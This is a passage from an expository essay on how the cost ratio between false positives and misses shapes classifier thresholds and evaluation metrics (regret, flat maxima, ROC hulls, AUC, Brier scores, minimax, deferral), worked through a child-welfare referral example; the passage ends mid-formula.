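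If the director's values are vague, the agency can settle on 7 without contradicting anything she believes. But if the two groups disagree, both will think 7 is mistaken, and the charity will think it leaves children in danger. More questions may help the director work out what she thinks, but putting them to the groups will only confirm that they disagree. If the agency averages the groups' numbers, the weights determine how much each group's opinion counts, and no longer express anyone's confidence. If it passes unclear cases to a caseworker, whichever side she happens to agree with will get its way.

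In a dispute, it therefore matters how the agency reaches its number, not only what the number is. People who lose an argument over r have more reason to accept the result if they had a say, if the agency gave its reasons, and if they can reopen the question later. The procedure also affects whether people report their views truthfully. Suppose that five members of a board hold ratios of 5, 6, 10, 18 and 20, and the agency uses the average, 11.8. The member who holds 20 can raise the average to 27.8 by claiming 100. If the agency uses the median instead, it gets 10 with or without the exaggeration. In the referral example, a majority would also prefer 10 to any other ratio, because each member's expected cost rises steadily as the threshold moves away from the one he or she thinks best. But the fairness of a vote depends on who can vote, and the parents whom the agency investigates and the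 children whom it misses are unlikely to sit on the board.

In real disputes, people's values are usually vague as well, which can make the disputes easier to settle. If the parents' association would accept any ratio from 3 to 8 and the charity any ratio from 6 to 20, the agency can choose 7 without overruling either group. If it had pressed each group for a single figure and been told 5 and 12, it would have missed that option.

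## Mathematical results: what follows from using the wrong costs

If an agency uses a cost ratio of 7 when its considered values would support 10, we can calculate how much the error adds to the total misclassification cost. For moderate errors the increase is surprisingly small, but the number of people whose treatment changes is not small.

### The regret of a wrong threshold

For a family with a calibrated score of s, the expected cost of leaving it alone exceeds that of investigating it by

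rs − (1 − s) = (1 + r)(s − t*),

where t* is the right threshold, 1/(1 + r). A wrong decision about one family therefore costs 1 + r times the distance between its score and the right threshold. If r is 10 and the agency leaves alone a family with a score of 0.15, it loses 11 × 0.059, or the equivalent of 0.65 needless investigations. If the family's score is 0.10, the loss is only 0.1.

Using a wrong threshold t leads to wrong decisions only about families with scores between t* and t. Adding up their losses gives the regret per case:

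regret = (1 + r) × ∫ |s − t*| f(s) ds,

where the integral runs between the two thresholds and f(s) is the density of scores, meaning how thickly cases lie around s. If the false-positive cost isn't 1, the factor in front is the sum of the two costs. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, scales the costs to add up to 1, so that the excess cost of a wrong decision is simply the distance from the threshold. The formula assumes that the wrong costs affect only the threshold. Costs used during training can change the scores as well.

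When t is close to t*, the density hardly changes between them. If the threshold is off by δ, the agency treats a share of about f(t*) × |δ| of cases differently than it would at t*, and these cases are on average about |δ|/2 from t*. The regret is then about (1 + r) × f(t*) × δ²/2. Doubling a small error therefore doubles the number of cases treated differently and quadruples the regret, approximately.

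Suppose the agency's true r is 10. Out of 10,000 referrals, the best policy leads to 3,470 needless investigations and 229 misses. If each miss counts as 10 needless investigations, the total is equivalent to about 5,760 needless investigations. If the agency sets the threshold 0.01 too high, as if r were 8.9, it fails to investigate 402 families that it should, and the total rises by only 22, or 0.4 per cent. If it sets the threshold 0.02 too high, as if r were 8, it fails to investigate 769 such families, and the total rises by only 82, or 1.4 per cent.

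### The flat maximum

Decision researchers call this pattern a flat maximum, because a graph of expected value is nearly level around its highest point. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) examined it in psychological experiments that paid people for correct answers. The payments were meant to encourage people to report accurately what they had seen or heard.

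In one example, a person has to say which of two lights is brighter and earns the same amount for a right answer either way, so she should switch answers when her probability that the first is brighter passes one half. If her probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she loses at most about 8 per cent of her best possible earnings with any cutoff from a quarter to three quarters, which corresponds to cost ratios from 3 down to one third, so she has little reason to choose her cutoff carefully.

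Von Winterfeldt and Edwards wrote that others had already "rediscovered, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times" that such maxima are flat. They concluded that eliciting exactly the right values is unimportant, and thought this might explain why the world keeps working even though people make such bad decisions. They added that decision analysis can still be worthwhile when the stakes are very large, since even a small percentage is then a lot of money.

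A flat maximum also makes the right threshold hard to find by trial and error. An agency that moved its threshold slightly and compared its costs from one year to the next would probably see only chance variation. In Maddox and Bohil's *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization*, people sorted stimuli when the two kinds of correct answer had unequal payoffs. Their performance improved when the feedback was based on what an optimal classifier would do, but stayed relatively stable when the feedback was based on the objectively right answers.

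The referral example shows what happens with larger errors. In this table the true r is always 10.

| Ratio the agency uses | Families investigated | Families treated differently | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,241 (42%) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,938 (19%) | 2,303 | 15% |
| 20 | 6,446 (64%) | 2,205 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 (0.2%) | 4,221 | 72% |

Setting the cost ratio at double or half its true value raises the total cost by only 10 to 15 per cent, but it changes the decision for more than a fifth of all families. The increase is small because the gains offset most of the losses. If the agency uses a ratio of 20 instead of the true ratio of 10, it finds 150 more children. Finding them is worth 1,500 needless investigations at the true ratio but takes 2,055, a net cost of a little over 550. If the agency uses 5, it spares 2,016 families a needless investigation but misses 287 more children,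 a net cost of about 850. These gains and losses fall on different people, so they don't cancel for the families even though they nearly do in the agency's total.

Percentages of total cost also depend on the baseline. Without any software, the agency could investigate everybody, at a cost of 9,000 needless investigations, or nobody, at a cost equivalent to 10,000. At the right threshold, the software saves about 3,240 compared with the better of these options. Using a ratio of 5 loses 26 per cent of that saving, and using 20 loses 17 per cent. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards suggested a similar yardstick, the gap between the best strategy and one that ignores the evidence. By this standard, a ratio of 1 is worse than having no software, because its total cost of 9,900 is higher than that of investigating every family.

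### What a compromise costs each side

The parents' association puts the ratio at 5 and the children's charity puts it at 20, so they have no agreed true ratio. The same formula gives the regret of any policy, judged by each side's values.

| Ratio the agency uses | Extra cost as the association sees it (r = 5) | Extra cost as the charity sees it (r = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 65.5% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 13.2% |
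| 20 | 46.9% | 0 |

If one side accepts the other's ratio, its cost is higher than under its own policy, by 47 per cent for the association or 65 per cent for the charity. If they settle on a ratio of 10, each faces an increase of 13 to 15 per cent. Tossing a coin to decide whose ratio to use would be worse for both than settling on 10, with expected increases of 23 per cent for the association and 33 per cent for the charity.

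A small move away from a side's preferred threshold, like a small error, barely raises that side's own cost, because it changes decisions only for families about whom that side was nearly indifferent. The other side cares much more about those families. If the association moves from 5 to 6, its own cost rises by 1 per cent, while the charity's loss falls from 65 to 48 per cent. If the charity moves from 20 to 16, its cost also rises by about 1 per cent, and the association's loss falls from 47 to 36 per cent. Two groups that would never agree on a ratio might still agree to these moves.

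Real disputes can be narrower than this one. Flores and colleagues describe a disagreement over how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before she is offered tamoxifen, a drug that lowers that risk. A historical standard put the threshold at 1.66 per cent, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3 per cent, and other authors use 2 per cent. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios of about 59, 32 and 49, so the extremes differ by less than a factor of two. If patients' risks are spread smoothly over that range, a threshold in the middle should add little expected loss under any of these ratios, though the choice would still determine whether many women are offered the drug.

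The calculation shows that two sides with very different ratios can both have good reason to prefer a compromise to a gamble on winning outright. It doesn't show that 10 is fair. The charity would see 150 more missed children than under its own policy, and might not accept that this amounts to a 13 per cent loss. The calculation also uses both ratios as stated, which rewards a group for exaggerating.

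### Why the average depends on the unit

The agency might prefer to treat the two ratios as equally likely and minimise the expected cost, but this produces several answers.

If a needless investigation costs 1 on both views, a miss costs 5 on one view and 20 on the other. The average is 12.5, so r is 12.5. If a miss costs 1 on both views instead, a needless investigation costs 0.2 on the first view and 0.05 on the second. The average is 0.125, so r is 8. The agency would investigate 5,002 families in the first case and 3,464 in the second, even though each group's values and the probabilities are the same in both.

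This happens because a ratio of costs doesn't determine their overall size, so the choice of unit affects how much each view influences the average. If a needless investigation costs 1, a miss costs 20 on the charity's view and 5 on the association's, so the charity's view has more influence. If a miss costs 1 instead, a needless investigation costs 0.05 on the charity's view and 0.2 on the association's, so the association's view has more influence.

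Other conventions give other answers. Flores and colleagues adopt a cost model that fixes the harm of an undetected case at 1 and varies the burden of acting on any flag, correct or not. This amounts to averaging the two thresholds, which gives a ratio of 8.3. A common convention in medical research fixes the benefit of treating a sick patient at 1. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, regard this as arbitrary and instead set the smaller of the two costs to 1, which here gives 12.5 again. The geometric mean, the square root of 5 × 20, is 10 whichever error serves as the unit. That makes it attractive, but it also rests on an assumption about stakes, since for two equally likely ratios it is the answer we get by assuming that the product of the two costs is the same on both views.

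The parties' reasons for disagreeing sometimes determine which error's cost to use as the unit. In prostate cancer screening, an example from Flores and colleagues, patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. A missed cancer is then the natural unit. If the association and the charity agree on how unpleasant a needless investigation is, and disagree only about the harm to a child left in danger, the agency should fix the cost of an investigation and use 12.5. If they disagree about both harms, no choice of unit is neutral.

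Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what someone should do if she is unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is to weight each theory's valuation of an option by the probability that the theory is correct, then choose the option with the highest total. But this requires knowing how a large wrong according to one theory compares with a small wrong according to another, and the theories may not provide a way to compare them. Ted Lockhart, in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), instead favour giving each theory's valuations the same variance across options when no direct comparison is possible.

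Lockhart's rule gives the agency a ratio of 9.2 if it counts every possible threshold as an option, and 9.3 if it counts only thresholds between those of the two groups. The difference is small, but it illustrates a common objection to such rules, which is that ruling out options nobody would choose can change which of the remaining options comes out best.

Because of the flat maximum, the choice of unit may not matter much for total cost. If the true ratio were 10, using 8 or 12.5 would raise total cost by less than 1.5 per cent. But those two ratios lead to different decisions about 1,538 families, and an agency would struggle to tell any of them that the decision depended on its choice of unit.

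### One wrong ratio or a different one for each case

Suppose now that the agency no longer applies a single ratio to everyone. The true ratio is 10, but two supervisors share the referrals at random, one using 5 and the other 20. The total cost is then 12 per cent above the minimum, midway between the costs of using 5 throughout and 20 throughout. By this measure alone, the inconsistency does about as much harm as using either wrong ratio consistently.

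It is worse in other respects, because what happens to the 4,508 families between the two thresholds depends on who handles the file. The agency has an even chance of treating two of these families differently when they have the same score, whereas it would treat them alike if it used a single wrong ratio.

The inconsistent agency, like the supervisor who changed her ratio between Monday and Friday, makes more of both kinds of error than it needs to. It averages 3,489 needless investigations and 297 misses, compared with 3,470 and 229 if it used a ratio of 10 for everybody. Always using 5 would at least suit somebody whose ratio is 5, but the mixture isn't the best policy for anybody, whatever their ratio.

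For small errors, a simple formula covers both problems. Suppose the threshold is too high or too low by b on average, and also varies from case to case with a variance of σ². The average regret is then about

(1 + r) × f(t*) × (b² + σ²)/2.

A consistent error and random variation add to the cost in the same way, but they need different remedies. If the supervisors' ratios scatter around the right one, the agency can remove nearly all of the added cost by combining them into a single ratio and applying it to every case. Averaging does not remove a bias the supervisors share, and the agency can discover that bias only by questioning the ratio itself.

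Random variation is also harder to notice. The two supervisors together investigate an average of 4,192 families, close to the 4,241 that the right ratio would require, so the annual figures look normal. The agency would have to give both supervisors the same files to see the problem.

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards found that varying the cutoff reduces earnings little, even in an extreme case. In their brightness example, a person who picks a new cutoff at random on every trial loses no more than 12 per cent of her maximum earnings. But the variation makes her seem much less perceptive. They calculated that enough of it to cut her measured ability to tell signals from noise by 30 per cent would cost her less than 10 per cent of her earnings. An experimenter could easily mistake inconsistent standards for poor eyesight, and an agency could likewise blame its software for errors caused by its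 supervisors' inconsistent standards.

### When wrong costs do serious harm

The flat maximum depends on scores being spread smoothly. Some programs give large groups of people exactly the same score, and the cost then jumps when the threshold passes that score instead of growing gradually with the error. Suppose that 3,000 families score 0.10 and r is 10. If the threshold is 0.005 too high, the agency still investigates all of them and loses nothing. If it is 0.01 too high, the agency leaves all 3,000 alone, which raises the cost for that group by 300. The same error raised the cost by only 22 in the smooth example.

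Scores clustered right at the correct threshold do little harm, because each wrong decision there adds almost no loss. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards noted that scores very close to the best cutoff, or very far from it, make the maximum even flatter. The damage is greatest when the group's scores are some distance from the correct threshold but still between it and the wrong one. If those 3,000 families scored 0.15, an agency that used a ratio of 5 would lose 1,950 on them alone.

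Miscalibration, a more common problem, makes the threshold wrong even if the costs are right. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) describes a classifier for finding malicious edits, where a false positive costs more than a miss. The threshold calculated from the costs did worse than one found by testing different values on a separate set of edits, and the better threshold was consistently higher. When a false positive cost more than 30 times as much as a miss, the best threshold was 1, and the classifier was useless for telling edits apart.

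Small errors in the scores do not always have tiny effects either. Sharma proves that, with one fixed threshold, the excess cost of a decision can grow in direct proportion to the error in the score, rather than to its square. For example, if a family's true risk is just below the threshold and its score is just above it, halving both distances halves the cost of the mistake but reduces the squared error to a quarter. A developer who watches only the squared error will therefore overestimate how fast the decisions are improving.

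An error in the threshold raises the total cost much more when the cost ratio is extreme. In the referral example, if r is 10 and the agency's threshold is five percentage points too high, its total cost rises by 7 per cent. If r is 99, the right threshold is 0.01, and the same error raises the cost by 93 per cent. Using the resulting threshold of 0.06 means treating a miss as only about 16 times as bad as a needless investigation. Agencies should therefore worry about threshold errors of a few percentage points when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, though they could ignore such errors at a ratio near 1.

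Rothblum and Yona show that a small calibration error can cause a large loss when the cost ratio is extreme. Their example concerns false positives, but the same holds for misses. Suppose that r is 99 and the software gives every family a score of 0, so the agency investigates no one, although one in twenty families has a child at risk. Leaving a family alone has an expected cost of 0.05 × 99, or 4.95, while investigating it has an expected cost of 0.95. The calibration error of five percentage points therefore causes a loss per family equal to that of four needless investigations.

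One proposal is to choose the threshold that minimises the worst-case regret when the scores' calibration error is within a given limit. If no score is off by more than five points, the agency can use the formula's threshold for any r up to 19. Above that, it should use a lower one, and from an r of 39 it should investigate everybody, because the scores are too unreliable to justify leaving anyone out.

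Rothblum and Yona tested a version of this rule on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted who would die within six months. The model was much less well calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen. At some thresholds, using it for these patients was worse than ignoring it and treating everyone or no one. The more cautious thresholds almost eliminated this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data and its scores were reliable, allowing for a large calibration error made decisions worse.

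All of these calculations add up costs over cases, which assumes that ten misses are ten times as bad as one, and this may not be true. If several children come to harm in one month, the agency may lose its director and the trust of the teachers who send it referrals. Wendt (1973), in *Some Criticisms of the General Models Used in Decision Making Experiments*, argued that nobody should simply maximise expected value unless they are infinitely rich, because one large loss can put a decision-maker out of business. He discussed a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, and suggested the weight should depend on how much the decision-maker can afford to lose.

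Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, study this problem for companies that might have to pay for their software's mistakes. In breast cancer screening, a missed cancer that leads to a lawsuit costs close to $1 million on average, while a false positive costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. They measure risk by the average loss in the worst scenarios. The best threshold still follows the usual formula, but with the cost ratio from those scenarios. If the ratio is the same in all scenarios, risk aversion doesn't change the threshold.

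They prove that the penalty for a wrong threshold grows at least as fast as the square of the error. In their case study, choosing the threshold to maximize accuracy raised this measure of risk by 77 per cent in routine screening and by 297 per cent in diagnostic examinations.

Finally, a small increase in total cost can hide a large burden on one group. Suppose the agency serves two districts of equal size with the same distribution of scores, and that its true ratio is 10. If it uses 5 in one district and 20 in the other, its total cost is 12 per cent above the best, as it was with the two supervisors. But it investigates 19 per cent of the referred families in one district and 64 per cent in the other. The agency is more likely to miss children in danger in the first district, and parents in the second face nearly four times as many needless investigations. The regret formula gives the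 same result in both cases because it measures how much harm the errors do, not who suffers it.

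## Mathematical methods for working with a range of costs

An agency that knows only that r lies between 5 and 20 can still use mathematical methods to choose its software, guard against the worst case or decide which families a person should look at. But each method makes some assumption about costs, and that assumption is often hidden in familiar performance scores.

### ROC curves and lines of equal cost

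A classifier's hit rate is the share of true cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other cases it flags. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. With a threshold of one in six, the agency's software finds 485 of the 1,000 children at risk and flags 16 per cent of safe families. With a threshold of one in 21, it finds 921 children and flags 61 per cent of safe families. A perfect classifier would find every child at risk and flag no safe families, which would put it in the top left corner of the graph.

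Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, bring in costs by drawing lines of equal cost across this graph. In the agency's case, one percentage point on the horizontal axis is 90 needless investigations, and one point on the vertical axis is 10 children found. If r is 10, finding 10 children is worth 100 needless investigations, so a rise of 0.9 points in the hit rate pays for a rise of one point in the false-alarm rate. Lines of equal cost therefore have a slope of 0.9. In general,

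slope = (1/r) × (number of negative cases / number of positive cases),

which for the agency is 9/r. To find the cheapest classifier, we slide a line with this slope towards the top left corner until it touches only the last achievable point.

The slope depends on both r and the base rate, the share of cases that are positive. If 2,000 of the 10,000 children were at risk, the slope at r = 10 would be 0.4, the same as at r = 22.5 with the present base rate. An agency unsure of both numbers can therefore express its uncertainty as a single range of slopes.

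### Two programs that change places

Suppose a vendor offers the agency the cruder program from the earlier example, which scores 1,000 families at 0.5 and the other 9,000 at 0.056. The table gives each program's total cost, counted in needless investigations, at its best threshold for each ratio.

| Cost ratio r | Current program | Two-score program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,030 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 5,760 | 5,500 |
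| 20 | 7,110 | 9,000 |

The two-score program has the lower misclassification cost up to a ratio of about 10.9, and the current program has the lower cost above it. The parents' association and the children's charity would therefore buy different software, even if they agreed on all the facts.

The agency can rule out some programs whatever the ratio. Suppose a third option is a checklist that flags 2,000 safe families and misses 400 children. The checklist finds 100 more children than the two-score program and makes 1,470 fewer false alarms than the current program does with its threshold for r = 10, so neither program beats it on both counts. But if the agency tossed a coin for each family to choose between those two programs, it would make about 1,985 false alarms and miss about 365 children, which is better than the checklist on both counts. The coin-tossing policy therefore has a lower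 cost than the checklist at any ratio. Since its cost is the average of the two programs' costs, at least one of them must also have a lower cost than the checklist.

The ROC convex hull is the boundary traced by a string stretched over the top of the points for the available classifiers, from the corner for flagging nobody to the corner for flagging everybody. Provost and Fawcett prove that a classifier can have the lowest expected cost for some cost ratio and base rate only if it lies on the hull. An agency can therefore discard every classifier below the hull, including the checklist, before anyone discusses values.

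A range of ratios corresponds to a section of the hull. For ratios from 5 to 20, the agency's slopes run from 1.8 down to 0.45, and the section with those slopes includes both programs. If the two groups agreed that r was at most 10, the section would shrink to a single point, which is the two-score program at its one useful threshold. They could then stop arguing about r, because every remaining ratio would lead to the same decisions.

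Provost and Fawcett give an example in which negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. The cost ratio could be anything from 10 to 25, but one of their models is best across that whole range. For ratios from about 1.7 to 10, each of three models is best for part of the range. In practice, the best model often changes with the cost ratio. When Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi compared classifiers on ten public data sets in 1998, only one data set had a classifier that was best at every cost ratio.

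They propose keeping every model on the hull and choosing among them when the system runs. This hybrid does at least as well as the best single model under any costs, but someone has to supply the costs at that point. Some goals, such as a fixed limit on false alarms, can also require a weighted random choice between two models, which would be hard to defend to parents whose investigation depended on it.

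An ROC graph shows which model is best but makes it hard to see by how much. Cost curves, which Drummond and Holte developed, plot expected cost on the vertical axis against a combination of cost ratio and base rate on the horizontal axis. A classifier with a fixed threshold becomes a straight line, and the lowest line at each point belongs to the best classifier there. In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) explain that the boundary these lowest lines form corresponds to the convex hull, and that it gives an optimistic picture because it assumes users always find the best threshold.

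### The costs hidden in AUC

Many researchers prefer one number to a graph. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The agency's current program has an AUC of 0.76, and the two-score program has an AUC of 0.72. A buyer who relied on AUC would therefore keep the current program, although its misclassification costs are higher at every cost ratio from 5 to 10.

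Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that AUC includes an implicit assumption about costs, even though it can be computed without specifying any. If users always choose the best threshold for their costs, AUC is equivalent to an average of their losses over many cost ratios, and the weight on each ratio depends on how many cases the model scores near the best threshold for that ratio.

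For the current program, AUC gives 45 per cent of the weight to ratios between 5 and 20, because 45 per cent of families have scores in the matching range. It gives 36 per cent to higher ratios and 19 per cent to lower ones. For the two-score program, it gives 10 per cent of the weight to a ratio of 1 and 90 per cent to a ratio of 17. The relative harm of a needless investigation and a missed child can't depend on which software the agency buys, yet AUC weights the ratios differently for each program. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the two numbers to decide who is taller.

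Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model. Ideally, an expert would supply them. As a default, Hand proposed a Beta(2,2) distribution over thresholds, which peaks at one half, where the two errors are equally bad. He admitted that this choice was partly arbitrary. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) later suggested a different default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*. The original default suits the agency badly because it gives less than 7 per cent of its weight to cost ratios between 5 and 20.

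Flach and colleagues replied that AUC is coherent if one drops the assumption that users choose the best threshold. They suppose that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, whatever the costs, and that costs are spread evenly over their range. Expected loss then falls linearly as AUC rises, and the weights on costs are the same for every model. They also argue that the H-measure is a variant of the area under the cost curve, and that its Beta(2,2) weights are no less arbitrary than even weights.

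The mathematics on both sides is sound, and the dispute is about how users behave. Flach and colleagues assume that users choose thresholds without regard to costs, so even a model that ranks every case perfectly has an expected loss of one quarter. That assumption poorly describes an agency that knows r is at least 5 and acts on it. It fits better when an agency's threshold depends on how many staff are at work that week. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for roughly that case, in which a quota limits the number of flags but isn't known in advance. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) similarly conclude that the right measure depends on what users will know about costs and how they will set the threshold.

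### Averaging over a range

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. It also averages costs over cost ratios. To show this for a single family with score s, we first scale the two costs to add up to 1, so that a false positive costs c, a miss costs 1 − c and the best threshold is c.

If the child is at risk, the agency makes a mistake whenever c is above s, and the mistake costs 1 − c. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, the cost is (1 − s)²/2. If the child is safe, the agency makes a mistake whenever c is at or below s, and the average cost is s²/2. Both averages are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average cost when every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Flores and colleagues call this cost regret because they compare each model with one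 that makes no mistakes. They state the theorem without the factor of two, which doesn't affect rankings.

The two-score program has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.072 against 0.082), whereas it does worse on AUC. But half of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds above 0.5, where a needless investigation would be worse than a missed child. Only 12 per cent falls on thresholds where a missed child would be 5 to 20 times as bad as a needless investigation. Assel and colleagues made the same objection about medical tests in 2017, arguing that the Brier score includes cost ratios that no clinician would consider plausible.

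Flores and colleagues use a bounded Brier score, which averages only over a chosen range of thresholds. Their method raises every predicted probability below the range to its lower end and reduces every one above the range to its upper end. It then computes the Brier score as usual and subtracts the score a perfect model would get after the same adjustment. For the agency, predictions of 0.3 and 0.9 both become 1/6, the upper end of its range. The difference between them doesn't matter because both lead to an investigation at every cost ratio from 5 to 20.

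On this measure, the two-score program's average cost is about 9 per cent lower than the current program's, but the result depends on how the average is defined. Weighting thresholds evenly puts 64 per cent of the weight on ratios between 5 and 10, where the two-score program is better. If the agency instead weights ratios from 5 to 20 evenly and counts costs in needless investigations, the current program has the lower average cost, about 6,040 against 6,600. This is the problem of units again, and Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their average has a clear meaning only if the harm of a missed case is the same at every cost ratio.

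Assel and colleagues preferred decision curve analysis, a method that Vickers and Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006. It plots a model's net benefit at each threshold. To calculate net benefit, an analyst divides the number of false positives by r, subtracts the result from the number of true cases found, and expresses the difference as a share of all cases. At r = 10, the agency's current program finds 771 children but leads to 3,470 needless investigations, so its net benefit is the same as finding 424 children with no needless investigations. The figure for the two-score program is 450. The analyst compares the models at each threshold that someone might reasonably use, without combining the results.

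Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit and their regret measure rank models in the same order at any given cost ratio. They also reran a simulation by Assel and colleagues of eight hypothetical ways to decide whom to treat. The ordinary Brier score ranked a highly sensitive test seventh, although it had the highest net benefit at a threshold of 5 per cent. The bounded score for thresholds from 5 to 20 per cent ranked it first. Treating everyone fared worse under the bounded score than under net benefit at 5 per cent, because that policy has no net benefit at 20 per cent.

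The choice of range can reverse a comparison on real data too. In the tamoxifen dispute, the competing thresholds run from 1.66 to 3 per cent. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk, one of which they had trained with an internal threshold of 2 per cent. That model had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, so a hospital using that score would have rejected it. But over the disputed range, which is the one relevant to the hospital's decision, its score was about 18 per cent better than theirs, and it stayed ahead when the researchers moved the ends of the range moderately.

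Few researchers use the Brier score or its relatives, which appeared in fewer than 15 per cent of the conference papers that Flores and colleagues reviewed. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML and FAccT. At CHIL, a health conference, AUC appeared in 79 per cent of the relevant papers. A language model did the counting, and the researchers checked only a handful of its counts by hand, but the gaps are too large for a few errors to matter.

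### Preparing for the worst ratio

An agency that doesn't want to weight the ratios can follow Wald's minimax rule and choose the classifier whose highest possible cost is lowest. Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, study this rule for a set of cost matrices, which might come from different experts or places of use. They prove that the minimax classifier is always either the best classifier for a single matrix in the set or the minimax classifier for some pair of them.

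The proof is mostly geometric. The classifiers on the hull can be arranged in a line from the one that flags the fewest cases to the one that flags the most. Along this line, the total cost under any one matrix falls to a minimum and then rises. The worst-case cost at each point is the height of the highest curve there. Its minimum must be either the bottom of one curve or a point where a falling curve crosses a rising one, since anywhere else, moving slightly to one side would reduce the worst-case cost. The two crossing curves belong to the pair of matrices in the theorem. With 20 experts, the agency can therefore solve 20 ordinary problems and 190 problems with two matrices each, then pick the best result.

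If everyone puts the cost of a needless investigation at 1, the highest ratio alone determines the policy, as before. If that cost is also disputed, the ratios are not enough. Suppose the parents' association puts a needless investigation at 2 and a miss at 10, while the charity puts them at 1 and 20. Their ratios are still 5 and 20, but neither matrix is higher in both costs. With the current program, the minimax threshold is then 0.107. At that threshold there are ten false positives for each miss, and the total cost is about 8,700 under either matrix. Some work on training with cost intervals rescales every matrix so that one error costs 1, but Wang and Tang warn that this makes total costs meaningless to compare across matrices.

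At that threshold the two totals are equal, but the association's is 8 per cent above the lowest it could have had, and the charity's is 23 per cent above. The minimax rule doesn't account for this difference because it depends only on the highest total. It also doesn't account for how many people hold each view or how plausible the view is. Suppose twenty experts all set the cost of a needless investigation at 1, but one puts r at 50 and the other nineteen put it at 5. Under the minimax rule, the agency must investigate 8,368 of its 10,000 families. This limits the total cost if the costliest view is right, but makes it higher than necessary if any other view is right.

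### Passing unclear cases to a person

The agency could let the software decide only when every admissible ratio gives the same answer, and refer the remaining 4,508 families to a reviewer. Whether this saves anything depends on the cost of a review. Suppose a reviewer telephones the school and always finds out whether the child is at risk. At r = 10, errors on the clear cases cost as much as 2,244 needless investigations, compared with 5,760 when the software decides every case. The difference is 3,516, or 0.78 per review, so referral lowers the total cost if a review costs less than 78 per cent as much as a needless investigation.

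The break-even price of a review is 0.48 at r = 5 and 0.90 at r = 20. If a review costs 0.6, the charity will think the reviewers are worth paying for and the association won't. Deferral therefore turns the agency's dispute over r into a dispute over the review budget.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a review costs 0.5 and r is 10, deferral is no longer worthwhile once reviewers misjudge about 15 per cent of the families sent to them.

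*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, a 2026 benchmark by Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, tested a form of deferral on 15 public data sets, including records of credit defaults, truck failures and hospital readmissions. The software used past cases to set a separate threshold for each class, so that the set of plausible labels would include the true one about 90 per cent of the time in both classes. It classified a case if exactly one label was plausible and otherwise deferred it. The main comparison fixed the cost ratio r at 10, so deferrals reflected uncertainty about the true label, not disagreement about r.

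When a review cost half as much as a false positive, deferring some cases to reviewers cut the average cost per case by 39 per cent, from 0.510 with the best threshold alone to 0.313. The reduction ranged from 14 per cent for credit defaults to 65 per cent for truck failures, where the software deferred about a third of cases. As the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50 times that of a false positive, the break-even cost of a review rose from 0.82 to 4.35. Deferring to imperfect reviewers still reduced costs as long as their error rate stayed below 18 per cent.

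These figures are probably too favourable. The main comparison assumes that reviewers are always right, and the paper gives the cost without reviewers as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another without explaining the difference. Its most cautious method sent an average of 72 per cent of cases to reviewers. At 0.5 per review, those reviews alone would cost 0.36 per case, more than the reported total of 0.313. The paper also warns that a queue grows without limit if cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, and that tired reviewers make more mistakes.

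### The ends of the range

All of these methods require someone to choose a range first. The two-score program is better at every ratio from 5 to 10, and the current program is better at every ratio from 11 to 20. Whoever chooses the range can therefore determine which program the agency buys without naming a preferred ratio.

Flores and colleagues suggest that clinicians find the lower end of the range by asking when a treatment's harms would outweigh any realistic benefit, and the upper end by asking what level of certainty is more than any patient would demand before acting. These questions are sensible and easier to answer than a request for an exact number. But the answers are value judgements that depend on whose idea of a realistic benefit counts and which patients the clinicians have in mind.

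A range of costs alone also isn't enough to decide a case. Wang and Tang note that, with ROC analysis, one can build a classifier without any cost information but still needs a cost matrix to move its threshold. For a family with a score of 0.08, investigating has the lower expected cost if r is above 11.5, and leaving the family alone does if r is below 11.5. The agency can postpone choosing a ratio while it compares programs, but when that family's referral arrives, it has to decide whether to investigate.

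## Training experiments: what learning algorithms do with the costs they are given

So far the agency has applied the cost ratio only after its software has produced scores. It could also use the ratio earlier, while the software is learning from past records. In experiments the two methods often lead to different decisions, although in theory they should lead to the same ones, and the costs that work best in training are not always the true costs.

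### Two places for a cost

A learning algorithm fits a classifier by reducing its loss on past records. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. If the classifier estimated a 0.2 probability of risk for a child who was at risk, the loss is 1.61. If it estimated 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

To use r in training, the agency multiplies the loss for every child at risk by r. This inflates the scores. Where the true risk is q, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

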